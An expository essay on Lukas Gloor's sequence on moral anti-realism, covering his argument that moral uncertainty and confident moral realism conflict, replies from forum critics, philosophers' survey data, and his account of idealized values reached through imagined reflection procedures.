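# Lukas Gloor on moral uncertainty, moral realism and metaethical fanaticism

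## Moral realism and anti-realism as Gloor defines them

Moral realism is the view that there are moral truths that do not depend on what any speaker thinks, and moral anti-realism is its denial. Both belong to metaethics, the branch of philosophy concerned with what moral claims are about and whether any of them are true. Which acts are right is a question for normative ethics. Lukas Gloor has defended a form of anti-realism in a nine-post sequence on the Effective Altruism Forum, the main discussion site of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. Much of the sequence discusses what people who are unsure about morality are unsure about, and how they should reason while they remain unsure.

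The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works to prevent suffering on a very large scale, funded Gloor's work on the early posts and lists the project among its research as *Sequence on moral anti-realism* (2020). Three of the nine posts bear most directly on uncertainty. The fifth, *Metaethical Fanaticism (Dialogue)* (17 June 2020), is an imagined conversation between a moral realist named Bob and a superintelligent AI. The sixth, *Moral Uncertainty and Moral Realism Are in Tension*, appeared on 25 January 2022, and the ninth, *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, appeared between 3 February and 2 April 2022. The other six provide background by surveying metaethics, arguing against particular kinds of realism, and explaining how to reason about ethics without realism.

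### Three kinds of uncertainty

Gloor takes the definition of moral uncertainty from *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), by the philosophers MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord. They define it as being unsure what one morally ought to do, all things considered. Because of the phrase "all things considered", someone may be sure that lying is usually wrong and that protecting a friend is usually right, and still be morally uncertain when only a lie will protect the friend.

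A donor might be choosing between a charity that treats sick people now and one that tries to lower the risk of human extinction. The donor may not know how far the second charity would lower that risk, which is empirical uncertainty that better evidence would reduce. Even with all the evidence, the donor might still face moral uncertainty about whether it would be a moral loss if billions of happy future people never existed, or whether nobody is worse off for never having been born. Andrew Sepielli, in *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, examines the view that we ought to treat moral doubts more or less as we treat doubts about ordinary facts, which would mean giving each moral answer a probability and acting accordingly.

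The comparison works best if the moral question has an answer in the way the factual one does, and the donor may doubt that too. Metaethical uncertainty is being unsure whether moral realism or anti-realism is true. In the donor's case, this means being unsure whether there is any fact, independent of what people think, about the value of future lives. Philosophers also argue about what ordinary speakers mean by words such as "wrong", and one can be unsure about that as well, but Gloor is concerned with whether a far-reaching moral reality exists, whatever people mean. The sequence's main argument about uncertainty is that the donor cannot be unsure about the moral question and also confident that realism is true.

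### Three views that go by the name of realism

Whether that argument succeeds depends heavily on what "realism" covers. The most ambitious version rests on irreducible normativity, the idea that there are facts about what we ought to do and that they cannot be restated in non-normative terms. Philosophers call this non-naturalist realism. Derek Parfit, one of its best-known defenders, gave the example that we always have a reason to want to avoid being in agony. He rejected sceptics' attempts to restate this as a claim about psychology, such as that we hate agony or would still want to avoid it after learning all the relevant facts. For the non-naturalist, even a creature indifferent to agony would have this reason, so a paraphrase in terms of wants leaves out what the word "reason" was meant to capture. Similarly, Bob in Gloor's dialogue wants his AI to do what is truly good and admits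 that he cannot put this in different terms.

Naturalist moral realism, in ordinary academic use, covers any view on which moral facts are natural facts, such as facts about pleasure or satisfied desires. Gloor (2022) uses the term more narrowly in *The Life-Goals Framework*, where naturalist moral realism is true if philosophically sophisticated reasoners would converge on one answer under ideal conditions. They might all settle on the same aim for their own lives, or they might all give the same well-specified account of "altruism/doing good impartially", whether or not any of them felt moved to act on it. If they rejected the question, or judged several incompatible answers equally defensible, realism of this kind would be false. The view is thus a prediction about what people would conclude, and in the final post Gloor therefore treats it as something a person can be empirically wrong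 about, even though nobody can test it today.

Gloor raises two objections to this definition. The first is that "sophisticated" and "ideal conditions" are loose terms, and the result could depend on how they are defined. The second is that agreement would prove little, since the reasoners could happen to share the same subjective values. He replies to the first that we can imagine agreement so robust that the details of the set-up make no difference, and that the definition is meant for at least those cases. I find nothing wrong with that as a definition, but he concedes more in reply to the second.

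Gloor holds that once we reject irreducible normativity, every answer in philosophy appeals in some way to how we reason, so all answers are subjective in some sense. A non-naturalist will say that a taste is no less subjective because everyone shares it. But convergence would still matter in practice, because someone who learned that all careful reasoners reach the same view, wherever they began, would have little reason to trust their own starting point.

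Minimalist moral realism is far weaker than either. It holds that some moral statements are clearly true, such as Gloor's example, "Torturing innocent children is wrong," but makes no claims about contested questions. Gloor is willing to call it true if people want to use the words that way, and thinks a fair amount follows from such uncontroversial premises. A vague utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by how well everyone fares without specifying the details, may be self-evident as an account of what is desirable from an altruistic standpoint, though not of anyone's obligations. Gloor also suspects that roughly this kind of insight drew many people to effective altruism.

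But the details that the minimalist view leaves blank are the ones effective altruists disagree about. One is population ethics, the study of how to value the creation of new people, and the donor's choice depends on it. Another is which theory of well-being is right. Suppose a machine could supply any experiences a person liked, for life. Someone who thinks that only pleasure is good for people has a strong reason to plug in, while someone who thinks that people need real friendships and achievements has a strong reason to stay out. Knowing that torture is wrong doesn't help with either question. Gloor therefore reserves the name "moral realism" for versions that would settle such disputes.

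Peter Railton argued in a 1986 paper that what is good for a person depends on that person's own desires, and that morality considers everyone's good impartially. This view says much more than the minimalist one, and Gloor regards it as the best argument that altruism might have one correct reading, but he still finds it too weak to qualify as moral realism. If we take it as an instruction to satisfy everyone's preferences, we have to decide what counts as a preference in creatures whose wants conflict. We also have to decide what to do about preferences that do not exist yet, including whether we may create minds that would prefer constant misery to never having been born. Preferences also do not always match a person's welfare. Gloor compares someone who dreams of becoming emperor of a private planet with an activist who wants animals to suffer less. A preference utilitarian cares equally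 about helping both, and success might not make the activist any happier. This could be called altruism or fair dealing among people with different aims, and Railton's formula does not determine which.

### "Real" but under-defined

Gloor rejects irreducible normativity as a confused concept and expects that the convergence naturalist realism predicts will not occur. This leaves the position that Gloor (2022) summarizes in *Moral Anti-Realism: Introduction & Summary* as "Morality is 'real' but under-defined". The first half of the slogan distinguishes the view from a kind of moral atheism. On Gloor's account, people who give up moral realism still think the subject has structure and still care about moral arguments, whereas people who stop believing in God generally stop trying to work out what God is like. The second half means that some moral questions have several defensible answers, depending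 on what a person is interested in and which criteria they apply.

Gloor's final post illustrates this with people who grow up with a deep wish to become athletically fit and discover, as they study the matter, that fitness can mean different things. A marathon runner trains for one kind of body and a 100-metre sprinter for another. Each can rightly claim to be pursuing fitness while knowing that the other's claim is just as good, and there is no further fact about which of them is really fit. There are still facts about how to train for a marathon, and someone who never exercises has no claim to be fit. Gloor thinks that "doing good impartially" works in the same way. Its core is clear enough, but in areas such as population ethics careful people can extend it in different directions without making a mistake.

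The analogy shows that such a situation is coherent, but not that morality is in it. For that, Gloor relies on long-standing disagreements among able philosophers, including disagreements among utilitarians about well-being and population ethics. This evidence is suggestive at best, because no philosopher has yet had anything like ideal conditions to think in. Gloor is fairly cautious here, calling anti-realism "likely" correct.

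None of this implies nihilism, in the sense that nothing matters. The runner does not stop caring about running after meeting a sprinter. Someone who wants to help people because of what illness and poverty do to them can keep that motive after concluding that other reasoners would draw the boundaries of altruism elsewhere. Nor does it follow that every answer is equally good, since an under-defined concept can still have wrong answers. Gloor's deliberately silly examples are sorting pebbles and putting cheese on the moon, which have little to do with altruism on any reading. People can also be wrong about the facts, reason from confused premises, or misjudge what they would value if they were wiser and better informed.

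The sporting comparison understates how much moral views can conflict. Sprinters do not get in the way of marathon runners, but two altruists with different views about creating new people may want opposite things from the same government. Gloor deals with this by splitting morality into two questions, what to aim for and how to treat people who aim for something else. He argues that a person can hold firm moral views without feeling entitled to override everyone else's, just as a committed Democrat can care a great deal about winning and still respect the democratic process.

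Gloor calls the aims in the first of those questions life goals, meaning aims around which people choose to organise their lives. Gloor formally defines a life goal as "a terminal objective toward which someone has successfully adopted an optimizing mindset". "Terminal" means that the person wants it for its own sake. Someone with an optimizing mindset guards the aim against unwanted change, pursues it in every part of life, and looks for better ways to achieve it. A doctor who cares intensely about saving lives on the ward, but never asks whether a different career or a donation would save more, has what Gloor calls a life plan instead. Life goals are optional and need not be moral. Some people organise their lives around living as long as possible, others around being a good parent. Gloor thinks people choose life goals much as they choose careers, by imagining different futures and seeing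 which one they can identify with. Gloor therefore expects life goals to differ from person to person, even when everyone is well informed.

Gloor calls this position anti-realism, but many philosophers draw the line elsewhere. Geoffrey Sayre-McCord's widely used definition of realism requires only that moral claims be literally true or false and that some of them be true. The opening post of *Debate: Morality is Objective*, on the same forum, defines realism as the idea that some moral truths do not depend on what anyone thinks or feels about them. Under that definition, one such truth would be enough to make realism true, even if it had no bearing on population ethics. Some non-naturalists would define realism more narrowly because they find naturalist realism too watered down. Gloor concedes that naturalist realism is only a small step from anti-realism.

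## Why moral uncertainty and confident moral realism conflict

People who are morally uncertain have only a vague grasp of the moral reality that realists believe in. Gloor asks how, in that case, they can be confident that it exists. He argues the point informally, but it comes to five steps and a conclusion:

1. Moral realism worth the name says that contested moral questions, such as those in population ethics, have true answers.
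2. Anyone who is confident of this needs evidence that those answers exist.
3. Self-evident moral truths, such as the wrongness of torturing innocent children, do not provide that evidence.
4. The only thing that would provide it is convergence, meaning that sophisticated reasoners would reach the same answers under ideal conditions.
5. Anyone who could establish this convergence would already largely know what the answers are.

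So people who are unsure of the answers to moral questions have no good grounds for being confident realists. They should either be uncertain about metaethics too or be anti-realists.

The conclusion is about what people have reason to believe. Many people are in fact unsure about population ethics but quite sure that it has a right answer. The word "largely" in step 5 also allows some questions to stay open. In a forum discussion of an earlier post, Gloor allowed that people who accept hedonistic total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise the total balance of pleasure over pain, might still count as realists if they left open how much pleasure bees can feel. He challenges people who can't choose between that theory, a preference-based one and Kant's ethics to explain why they think their question has an answer independent of them.

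On the day the post appeared, a commenter called finm read it as saying that moral uncertainty makes sense only if realism is true. He objected that a person could be unsure between several moral theories and an error theory, the view that moral claims are meant to state facts but never do. Gloor replied that he was criticizing confident realism, and that his only complaint about the phrase "moral uncertainty" is that it is imprecise. A donor who doubts whether there is any fact about the value of future lives may want to handle that doubt differently from a doubt about what the fact is. Gloor rejects the view that nothing matters under anti-realism. If that view were right, the donor could ignore the possibility that there is no such fact, and the distinction would make no practical difference.

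### Facts that nobody could ever know

A realist might deny that confidence in moral realism requires a way to find the contested answers. Believers in irreducible normativity can argue that "Torturing innocent children is wrong" is self-evidently true and describes a reality independent of speakers, which proves that at least some moral facts exist. They can then be very unsure about the other moral facts, and even accept that some will never be discovered.

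Gloor argues that moral facts that nobody could learn, even in theory, would be pointless because they could never bear on a decision. He also finds the idea of such facts unintelligible. Perhaps we can speak of unknowable facts of some unknown kind, but if we call one a *moral* fact, we claim to know what kind of fact it is. That seems to involve knowing what would make it true, in which case it is knowable in theory.

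The charge of pointlessness shows that such facts don't help realism in Gloor's sense, which has to settle practical disputes. They could still exist, since a fact can be useless. The second objection makes a stronger claim, and as first worded it seems to rule out too much.

*We Should Be More Uncertain About Cause Prioritization Based on Philosophical Arguments* (Davis, 2025) argues that philosophical evidence is too weak to justify high confidence about which causes most deserve money. In July 2025, Gloor commented that the article should have said more about metaethical uncertainty, and summarised his own argument. Marcus A. Davis, the chief executive of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, was not persuaded. He replied that it is conceivable that we now have no way of finding out what caused the Big Bang or how life on Earth began, and yet there is a fact of the matter. He added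 that we know such facts belong to physics or biology and can rule out many candidate explanations, and he saw no reason why morality could not be similar.

Gloor answered that they had been talking past each other and that his original passage was not very clear. We may be unable to learn how life began, but an ideally placed observer with unlimited powers could. A science fiction writer could describe aliens in space suits running experiments on Earth 3.8 billion years ago, and readers would understand why the aliens' conclusions were justified. Gloor objects to facts that even fictional observers could not reach. However wise we make the observers, a believer in irreducible normativity can still ask whether they are correct about morality, without explaining what would make them correct.

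Gloor's reply deals with Davis's examples, but it limits the charge of emptiness to realists who reject every test like the one in step 4. Some realists may think that humans are not clever enough to work out population ethics but that ideal reasoners would be. Gloor's reply doesn't make their view unintelligible, but they need some reason to expect that the ideal reasoners would agree, so they have to pass the test in step 4.

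### From easy cases to hard ones

Suppose the donor stops appealing to unknowable facts and argues more modestly that realism is true because torture is wrong, and that the only open question is how much moral reality covers. It might cover only the obvious cases, or it might also cover the value of future lives. The first possibility is minimalist moral realism, which Gloor accepts. But a donor who is unsure whether moral reality covers more than the obvious cases is unsure whether realism in the sense of step 1 is true, and so has accepted the conclusion in different words.

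To avoid this, the donor would have to argue that the easy cases are evidence about the hard ones. Elsewhere in the sequence, Gloor explains why he thinks they are not. For example, nearly everyone accepts Parfit's claim that we always have a reason to want to avoid agony. Human psychology explains its appeal well enough, because hardly anyone is indifferent to agony and most of us feel for people who suffer it. Someone who thinks the hard questions have no single answer would expect just as much agreement about this claim. If the realist picks a disputed principle instead, they can't cite agreement and still have to explain what would make one side right.

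Gloor invented the term "super-reasons" for what is left if the realist has nothing to say here. Because of super-reasons, we ought to take certain actions, but we have no idea which ones. For all we know, we have a super-reason to clap our hands three times every Friday. Gloor accepts that most realists mean something better, but he argues that their concept is no better specified until they can say which principles count beyond the self-evident ones.

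Step 3 is worded more strongly than the argument requires. The argument works as long as the easy cases don't justify confidence in realism. A far-reaching moral reality would presumably include these cases, so finding them may raise the probability of realism a little, but it can't do so by much if anti-realists of Gloor's kind also expect to find them.

Davis thought Gloor had shown that we need strong evidence across most moral questions before asserting answers to most of them, but not that we can't be realists. He suspected that the dispute was about the word "realism", which Gloor perhaps didn't want to use for a view that leaves the contentious points open. Gloor agreed that he had defined realism to exclude such views and called this a semantic choice. He defended it by saying he had never heard anyone declare moral realism true and add that population ethics looks under-defined.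 The realists he meets in effective altruism usually assume that a correct theory also covers the contested areas.

The disagreement between Davis and Gloor about realism is largely verbal. Davis is comfortable with minimalist realism, and would choose among the remaining plausible options by combining the recommendations of different moral views. Gloor's disagreement with realists who expect population ethics to have a true answer is not just verbal, because they and Gloor make incompatible predictions about where careful reflection leads. There is also a more general case against treating disputes like this one as verbal. One strategy is to read some disputes about what exists as recommendations to use one set of concepts over another. *A Second-Order Moral Twin-Earth* (2026) describes two plainly conflicting positions on whether normative facts are real, and argues that this strategy cannot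 capture the conflict.

### Alchemy, counting and the animal behind the bushes

The most natural reply to the argument is that we can know something is there without seeing it clearly. If you glimpse a large grey animal behind some bushes, you may not know whether it is an elephant, a hippo or a rhino, but you can be sure it is an animal of some species. Similarly, early chemists and mathematicians seem to have been right that there was something to discover, even though they did not understand their subjects well.

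Derek Parfit compared ethics with mathematics at the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He wrote that non-religious ethics was still very young and that nobody could predict whether everyone would come to agree, as in mathematics, so "it is not irrational to have high hopes". Gloor notes the cautious wording and suspects that Parfit also thought a morally uncertain person could not be a confident realist. He adds that Parfit's hopes have arguably not come true.

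Gloor thinks the comparisons with chemistry and mathematics fail because the early concepts were not yet concepts of what people later discovered. Alchemists did not have in mind chemistry as Lavoisier understood it. Similarly, a cave dweller who counts mammoths might form the thought "counting and things related to it". Negative numbers seem to fit that description, but it is much less clear whether fractions, imaginary numbers, geometry or set theory do. Nothing in the cave dweller's head determines which of these the thought covers, so there is no correct answer about whether it already referred to all of modern mathematics.

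Elsewhere Gloor gives an example in which a little information settles many cases. A person who has forgotten everything except some basic chemistry learns the formula H2O. They can then distinguish ice, snow and water vapour from dry ice and the seas of Saturn's moon Titan, because they already know how chemical formulas work. Gloor says we have no equivalent background in ethics, where philosophers disagree about the methods as well as the answers. We may think we have a vague idea of something precise when nothing precise exists.

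The same point explains why the animal example is so persuasive. We have all seen large animals up close and know that each belongs to a species, so a grey shape is good evidence of a definite animal. But nobody has yet seen a contested moral question get an answer that everyone accepts as final.

The day after the post appeared, Shakked Noy commented that mathematicians postulate axioms, derive theorems, and adjust both over time until they fit together, and that moral philosophers appear to do the same. Noy added that the usual axioms of mathematics may be no less controversial than those of ethics. This is a serious objection to Gloor's contrast between mathematics and ethics, and he seems to have forgotten it by 2025, when he wrote that the post had met no pushback in three years.

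But Clarke-Doane, whose work Noy cited, does not give the realist much support. *Replies to Carroll, Horwich and McGrath* (Clarke-Doane 2024) defends a view on which there is a unique set of whole numbers but "myriad variations on other structures", all of them real. If ethics were like mathematics on this view, it might have a fixed core with many equally good extensions, which is close to what Gloor means by "under-defined". Philosophers also disagree about how determinate mathematics is. A 2020 survey by the philosophy index PhilPapers included a question about the continuum hypothesis, a well-known conjecture about the sizes of infinite sets. About 38% of those who answered thought it had a determinate truth-value, 29% thought it did not, and the rest gave other answers.

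In another forum discussion with Gloor, a realist made a better case for relying on an unclear concept of moral facts by claiming less for it. The realist's example was an ancient Egyptian surveyor who knows some practical trigonometry but has never heard of a proof. Asked whether there are mathematical facts, the surveyor could sensibly answer that there probably are, since different people keep arriving at the same results. Evidence comes in degrees, and a concept can be clear enough to count as plausible before it is fully clear. This seems right and doesn't conflict with Gloor's conclusion, because a surveyor who finds mathematical facts plausible is not yet confident of them. A kind of convergence also supports the surveyor's guess.

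### Could we know that reasoners would agree, but not on what?

Gloor accepts that convergence could make him a realist. If arguments for it succeeded, he writes, moral reality would be as plain to see as Mount Fuji on a clear summer day. Parfit thought he had found some of this convergence. He argued that supporters of utilitarianism, Kant's ethics and contractualism, which judges principles by whether people could reasonably reject them, are climbing the same mountain from different sides. Gloor finds a grain of truth in this, but thinks the agreement supports little more than minimalist realism.

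One might object that no such agreement could be trusted, because what people find self-evident changes over time, and sophisticated reasoners born in the 17th century would have disagreed with us. Gloor replies that by "morality" he means something that involves impartiality, and that past thinkers who did not adopt an impartial view were answering a different question. Those who did were sometimes far ahead of their time. Jeremy Bentham, born in 1748, argued for equal rights for women, the abolition of slavery and the decriminalisation of homosexual acts. However, Bentham is a single, well-chosen example, and requiring impartiality in advance removes much disagreement by definition. This requirement makes the test easier for realism to pass, but Gloor still expects realism to fail.

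Step 5 says that passing the test would require knowing the answers, but Gloor mentions one exception in a footnote. If someone whose philosophical judgment you trust tells you that moral realism is true, but not which moral view is correct, you could be confident of realism and still be morally uncertain. Gloor calls this exception trivial, presumably because you are relying on the expert's conclusion without having done the reasoning yourself.

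Other exceptions don't depend on an expert's philosophical judgment. Suppose a hundred careful reasoners from very different backgrounds study population ethics separately, under the best conditions anyone can arrange, and submit their conclusions in secret. A clerk compares the conclusions and announces only that they all match. Anyone who heard this would have strong evidence for naturalist moral realism in Gloor's sense, but would have learned nothing about whether it is good to create happy people. Such cases are familiar in mathematics. For example, a short proof shows that the first player in the board game Hex can always force a win, but doesn't show how.

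Weaker evidence of the same kind could come from history. If moral disputes had long tended to be resolved as people became better informed, we could expect the open ones to be resolved too, without knowing which side would win. The realist who described the Egyptian surveyor made roughly this argument, saying that a consistent trend matters more than present conflicts of intuition. Gloor largely agreed that present conflicts do not settle the question. He said his doubts about convergence also come from seeing *why* people disagree, since he thinks ethical debates keep getting stuck on differences in what people want to live for.

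So step 5 is false as a general claim, because someone can have evidence that an answer exists without knowing the answer. A weaker claim is that nobody today has strong evidence that reasoners would converge without knowing what they would converge on. This is much easier to defend and gives nearly the same conclusion, but the tension between moral uncertainty and confident realism then depends on our present evidence, which could change. Gloor's claim that moral uncertainty rules out confident realism "almost by necessity" is therefore too strong.

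### Trusting the philosophers

The exception for trusted experts also matters more in practice than Gloor suggests. In the 2025 exchange he remarked that when effective altruists are sympathetic to realism, it is often because they defer to professional philosophers. These people are relying on the exception. Davis made a similar appeal to expert opinion when he objected to Gloor's statement that anti-realism is "obviously true". He said that most English-speaking philosophers accept or lean towards realism, and that this is some evidence against Gloor, even if it is not compelling.

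The latest figures come from the same 2020 PhilPapers survey, in which 62% of those who answered the question accepted or leaned towards moral realism, 26% accepted or leaned towards anti-realism, and 12% gave another answer. The organisers invited 7,685 philosophers, mostly in English-speaking countries, and 1,785 completed the survey.

Gloor expects that philosophers would still disagree if the survey had used his definitions. By "obviously" he meant only that he has no doubts. He pointed out that many philosophers on both sides are confident, so anyone who thinks such confidence unreasonable has less reason to treat them as experts. He noted that around 70% of philosophers of religion believe in God, and few atheists feel bound to follow them. He thinks effective altruists are better people to consult, because they organise their lives around the answers.

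The last of these replies is the weakest, since having a lot at stake can distort a person's judgment as easily as sharpen it. The religious comparison isn't very close either, because people who believe in God may be more likely to take up the philosophy of religion, whereas the 62% comes from philosophers in every field.

Davis's article raises a more general difficulty for Gloor. Davis imagines ten rival accounts of the origin of life, decades of dispute about method, and little prospect of decisive evidence. He thinks an outsider should give no single account much more than a 10% chance, and that even a specialist should hardly go above 20%. He warns that the weakness of philosophical evidence may undermine strong anti-realist claims too. Gloor conceded that the evidence is brittle but said that anti-realism partly predicts this, because he thinks philosophers can never do better than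 compare analogies and see which appeal to them. He may be right, but a young science without good methods would look much the same to its practitioners. Metaethical uncertainty therefore looks safer than confident anti-realism, the other position Gloor leaves open to the morally uncertain.

But the survey does not support realists in the way the trusted expert in Gloor's footnote did. That expert had an answer but had not yet revealed it, whereas philosophers have published conflicting answers. The 62% also includes everyone who merely leans towards realism, and leaning is a form of metaethical uncertainty. On a separate question about more specific views of morality, which fewer participants answered, 32% favoured naturalist realism and 27% non-naturalism, while others preferred alternatives such as error theory. On what morality requires, 37% favoured virtue ethics, 32% deontology, which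 puts duties and rights first, and 31% consequentialism, with some people choosing more than one.

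## Moral uncertainty and reflection without moral realism

Giving up confident realism does not resolve moral uncertainty. The donor choosing between two charities may conclude that there is probably no fact about the value of future lives and still not know which charity to fund. Gloor asks what an anti-realist in this position is uncertain about, if it cannot be the moral truth.

His answer, in *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, is idealized values, which are what a person would value if they were perfectly wise and informed. The donor's hunch that future lives matter little is then a guess about what the donor would think after learning everything relevant, and it can be wrong. Idealized values also explain how a change of mind can be an improvement. Gloor says his own past changes of view did not feel random, because he was responding to arguments and to intuitions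 he had long held. If his values were whatever he cared about on a given day, each change would only have replaced one set of values with another.

### An older debate about the same problem

When Gloor announced this topic in January 2022, he wrote that he knew of "little discussion" of moral uncertainty under anti-realism. But philosophers had for years been discussing the version of the problem that concerns non-cognitivism, the view that moral judgements are desires, or something like desires, rather than beliefs. MacAskill and colleagues devote a chapter of their book to this version.

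They credit the problem to a 2002 paper by Michael Smith, and note that Lars Bergström had raised it in a textbook about a decade earlier. Moral judgements vary in how sure we are and in how much we think is at stake. Someone can be quite sure that bodily pleasure is moderately good, and much less sure that an autonomous life is extremely good. A belief can capture both, because we can believe more or less firmly that something matters a lot. A desire seems to vary only in strength, which cannot represent both at once.

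James Lenman's solution is very close to Gloor's. Lenman holds that people who wonder whether an act is wrong are wondering whether an improved version of themselves would disapprove of it. Their certainty is how strongly they believe it would disapprove, and the importance of the matter is how strongly it would disapprove. MacAskill and colleagues object that this covers only uncertainty about a matter of fact, because however we describe the improved self, we can still doubt whether what it approves of is right.

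Gloor can answer part of this objection, since he denies that contested questions have a further fact for the donor to remain unsure about. But the donor can raise the doubt in another form, by asking why one improved self should settle the question when a different route would have produced another. Gloor's idea was therefore less new than he thought, but he adds a detailed account of how someone might become an improved self and what could go wrong on the way.

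### The environment and the strategy

Gloor imagines a reflection procedure to make "perfectly wise and informed" more definite. It consists of an environment, which determines what a person has available, and a strategy, which is how the person uses it.

In his main example, the environment is a comfortable place to think, such as a mansion by a lake, with a superintelligent AI adviser that knows the schools of philosophy and tries not to favour any values. The donor could talk to simulations of historical figures or run experiments on simulated copies of themselves. One copy might discover effective altruism in San Francisco and another in Oxford, to see whether the place affects what they come to value. Others might live as someone of a different gender or social class. The copies report back, and the donor can let one of them decide. At the end, whoever is in charge gives the adviser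 a precise statement of values, which count as the donor's idealized values.

Nobody can do this today, but the donor can try to predict the result. Gloor thinks the effort is worthwhile when the added clarity outweighs the downside of acting on a less certain view in the meantime.

Reflection strategies range from conservative to open-minded. People with a conservative strategy already have convictions, meaning views they expect to keep and guard against unwanted change. Someone can have a strong opinion without having a conviction in this sense. For example, MacAskill and colleagues describe a person who swings between firm moral views depending on which newspaper they have read. That person may feel certain of each view without guarding any of them. People with an open-minded strategy try to learn as much as possible before they form convictions. Most people fall somewhere between the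 two, and many are conservative about some questions and open-minded about others. Even the most open-minded strategy has to become more conservative eventually, or it would never produce an answer.

Deferring to moral reflection means giving less weight to one's present views and more to whatever conclusions reflection would lead to. People defer more when their reflection strategy is more open-minded.

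### What could sway the result

The donor would have to make many choices about the procedure that have no obviously correct answer. Years of solitude might distort the donor's thinking, but companions would influence it too. The donor could choose to become more intelligent, but might not trust the judgment of the person they would become. The order in which the donor read different arguments could also matter. Gloor suggests a model in which people become more attached to their principles each time they reconcile them with their other beliefs. Under this model, an argument the donor read late would have to overturn a settled view that it might have helped to shape if the donor had read it earlier.

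A less obvious influence is the absence of urgent causes. In Gloor's example the outside world is on pause, so nobody is ill or poor and there are no factory farms to close. He quotes a blog post in which Nate Soares writes that wanting to change the world takes a kind of desperation, which comes from seeing more terrible problems than one person could ever work on. Gloor expects that without this pressure, people would be more drawn to safeguarding a future utopia than to fighting present suffering. He doesn't say whether this would be a distortion or a correction.

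Other outcomes are plain failures. The donor might spend centuries in pleasure simulations and forget why they came, or an outsider might tamper with the process. The adviser might steer the donor while believing itself neutral. The hardest failure to recognise is an argument that persuades by exploiting a quirk of the human mind. Gloor imagines a sweet so delicious that people would give up all their other values for more of it. They might feel convinced of a morality centred on sweets, but an onlooker would think something had gone wrong.

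Carlsmith (2021) gives a more realistic case in *On the limits of idealized values*. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists, and an altruist learns that it would do the same to them. It is unclear whether their idealized self should have read it. They might call it brainwashing before reading it, but afterwards they would say that it had opened their eyes. A realist could ask whether the altruist sees the moral truth before or after reading the novel, but an anti-realist has no such independent check.

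### Why no amount of deference suits everyone

If moral realism were true, it would be right to form convictions once the correct answers became clear. The same would hold under anti-realism if each person's idealized values were already fixed and only had to be discovered. Gloor accepts that strong deference would be wise in either case. But he thinks our idealized values are partly discovered and partly made, and he gives two reasons why open-mindedness is then not automatically best.

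First, setting up the procedure already requires convictions. Someone who trusts themselves to decide whether to upgrade their brain, and in what order to read the philosophers, can hardly say it is too early to trust their judgment about anything else. Second, many of us are more familiar with the basic moral questions than with designing a sequence of virtual-reality experiments. A person may reasonably be more confident that they want to help others than in their ability to build a procedure that would settle the matter well.

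The first reason, the need for judgment calls, shows that people must commit themselves at some point, but not that they should do so before reflecting. A donor who is unsure about the reading order could have different copies try different orders. If they all reached the same view, the choice of order would have been harmless. If they did not, the donor would still have to choose, but would know more about the choice. The case for early convictions therefore depends mainly on the second reason, and Gloor admits in a footnote that human fallibility is a reason both not to form convictions now and not to expect too much from reflection.

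Gloor also doubts that reflection would ever feel finished. More time and information would not change what it is like to wonder what to value, and many people might keep worrying that they were reflecting the wrong way. Carlsmith reached a similar conclusion by asking what could make one reflection procedure the right one. Giving us full information is not enough, because that information would not tell us how to settle a conflict between two things we care about. The procedure we favour now may be a mistake that a wiser self would avoid, but to choose the one our idealized self would favour, we first have to know how to idealize ourselves. Carlsmith compares the latter to saying that the best voting procedure is the one that the best voting procedure would select.

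Carlsmith thinks some choices would still be mistakes. Torturing cats would be one for him, because none of his remotely plausible idealized selves would want to do it. But where his idealized selves disagree, he thinks that "you must actively create yourself", a phrase Gloor adopts. Carlsmith also thinks a person could reject an idealized self's values even if every procedure led to that same self, whereas Gloor would regard such agreement as a good reason to defer.

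### When reflection gives two answers

Suppose the donor goes through the procedure twice. The first time, the donor starts by picturing the billions of happy lives that would never be lived if humanity died out, and comes to believe that creating happy people is a great good. The donor later meets the argument that nobody is worse off for never having been born, but dismisses it as a clever puzzle. The second time, the donor meets this argument first and builds a view around helping people who exist or will exist anyway. The appeal to billions of missing lives then looks like a trick of large numbers. Both times, the donor ends up knowing the same facts and arguments and is content with the result.

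If nothing else about the donor singles out one of these results, the donor's values are under-defined. Gloor calls a person's values under-defined when all the facts about their beliefs and psychology fail to identify a unique set of values as theirs. Values can be under-defined to different degrees, since ninety-nine runs in a hundred might agree, or only half. They can also be under-defined because the person sees all the options clearly and still finds every choice arbitrary.

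The forum discussion *Why should we care whether or not moral realism is true?* contains an early version of the proposal, with a warning that under-defined values can be hard to distinguish from uncertainty about one's values. The two feel alike. They differ in what would happen over repeated runs, which nobody can observe, so the donor may also be uncertain whether there is an answer at all.

Gloor chose population ethics as an example because he thinks altruism alone doesn't determine what to do there. If a wise and powerful guardian had to care for a fixed group of people, giving them what they want would be a fairly good policy. If the guardian can also create people, this policy is not enough, because how many people there will be and what they will want are still undecided. Some possible people would be grateful to exist, while others would be happy but think it would have been fine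 if they had never been born. Gloor adds that philosophers have proved that no theory of population ethics can satisfy every condition that seems reasonable, although he suspects that these impossibility theorems rely on hidden assumptions.

This reasoning depends on Gloor's view that ethics is about the interests of others. Someone who thinks pleasure is good wherever it occurs can add up the pleasure in a larger population without asking what anyone would have wanted. Gloor argues against this view of pleasure elsewhere in the sequence, but his reason for calling population ethics under-defined will not persuade a reader who holds it.

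Gloor doesn't think it is irrational to have under-defined values. Many gaps in a person's values would never affect what they do. People may also feel indifferent about questions on which experts disagree. Some may defer to reflection knowing that it might not give a unique answer, perhaps because they care most about the case in which realism is true.

Gloor sees a problem only when people would reason differently if they noticed what they were assuming. His example is someone who believes in moral realism and therefore distrusts their own intuitions wherever equally capable people disagree. If they came to think realism was probably false and waiting might leave them without definite values, they might stop suppressing their own opinions. Until then, their values are under-defined by accident. But if they distrust disputed intuitions out of deep principle rather than a belief about metaethics,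 they can keep doing so.

### Good and bad reasons

Gloor's advice is therefore about why a person defers, not how much. He thinks it makes sense to defer strongly if you have tried to form a view and remain unsure, or if you suspect that more science and philosophy would change how you see the options. It makes less sense if you have never practised forming views and take that as proof that you aren't ready. He also rejects other people's different basic intuitions as a reason to defer, along with an unexamined belief that nothing matters without realism.

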